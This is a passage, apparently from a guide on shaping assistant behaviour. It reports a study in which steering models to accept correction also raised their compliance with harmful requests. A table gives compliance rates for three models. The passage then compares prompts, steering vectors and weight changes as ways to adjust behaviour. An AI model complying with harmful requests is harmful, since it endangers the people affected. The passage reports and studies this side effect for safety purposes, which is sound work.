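Steering a model toward a harmless goal can make it less safe. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered models to be more willing to accept correction and found that the models also complied with more harmful requests.

To fix this, they replace part of the steered layer with a wider network in which only a few units are active at a time, so that different behaviours overlap less. They train it so that steering strengthens the wanted behaviour without changing answers to harmful requests, and so that the model behaves as before when steering is off. They then freeze the new network and build an ordinary steering vector for it. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests from collections not used in training.

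| Model | No steering | Contrastive activation addition | The same with STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11% | 46% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 26% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11% | 33% | 12% |

STR removed most of the added risk. Compared with ordinary steering, it raised willingness to accept correction by about 3 percentage points in the largest model and lowered it by about 1 point in the other two.

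However, STR loses much of steering's simplicity because the developer has to train part of the model. It also needs examples of the behaviour to protect. It might preserve the useful offer to write to the landlord, but the developer would have to think of including conversations of that kind in the training.

### Choosing between a prompt, steering and new weights

| | Rule in the prompt | Steering vector | Change to the weights |
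|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One sentence | About 50 to 70 pairs of texts | From about 100 examples to thousands of comparisons |
| Exceptions | The model judges each case | Usually the same push everywhere | Learned from examples on both sides of the boundary |
| Main side effects | The rule applies too widely | Many related behaviours change, often length and detail | Related habits can change too |
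| Running cost | Extra tokens in every request | Very little, but the developer needs access to the activations | None |
| Durability | Lasts while it is in the prompt, but can fade in long conversations | Lasts while the code runs, but a new model needs a new vector | Stays in the model, but later training can weaken it |

A prompt is enough if the assistant handles both the egg question and the landlord question correctly with the rest of the system prompt in place, and if an occasional unneeded offer does little harm. The developer should test this in long conversations as well as on single questions.

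Steering makes more sense when the developer wants less of a tendency everywhere, or when the model doesn't respond well to instructions. It is also easy to adjust, since changing the strength α takes no new data. If the vector and α are always the same, the developer can store their product in the model as a constant that the layer adds to its output. Constant steering is therefore a very small change to the weights, involving only 4,096 numbers for a layer with 4,096 activations.

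Training is worth the extra work when the correction has to hold in every product that uses the model, including those whose developers write their own system prompts. Those developers often use the model through another company's service and can't access its activations or weights, so a prompt may be the only fix they can make themselves.
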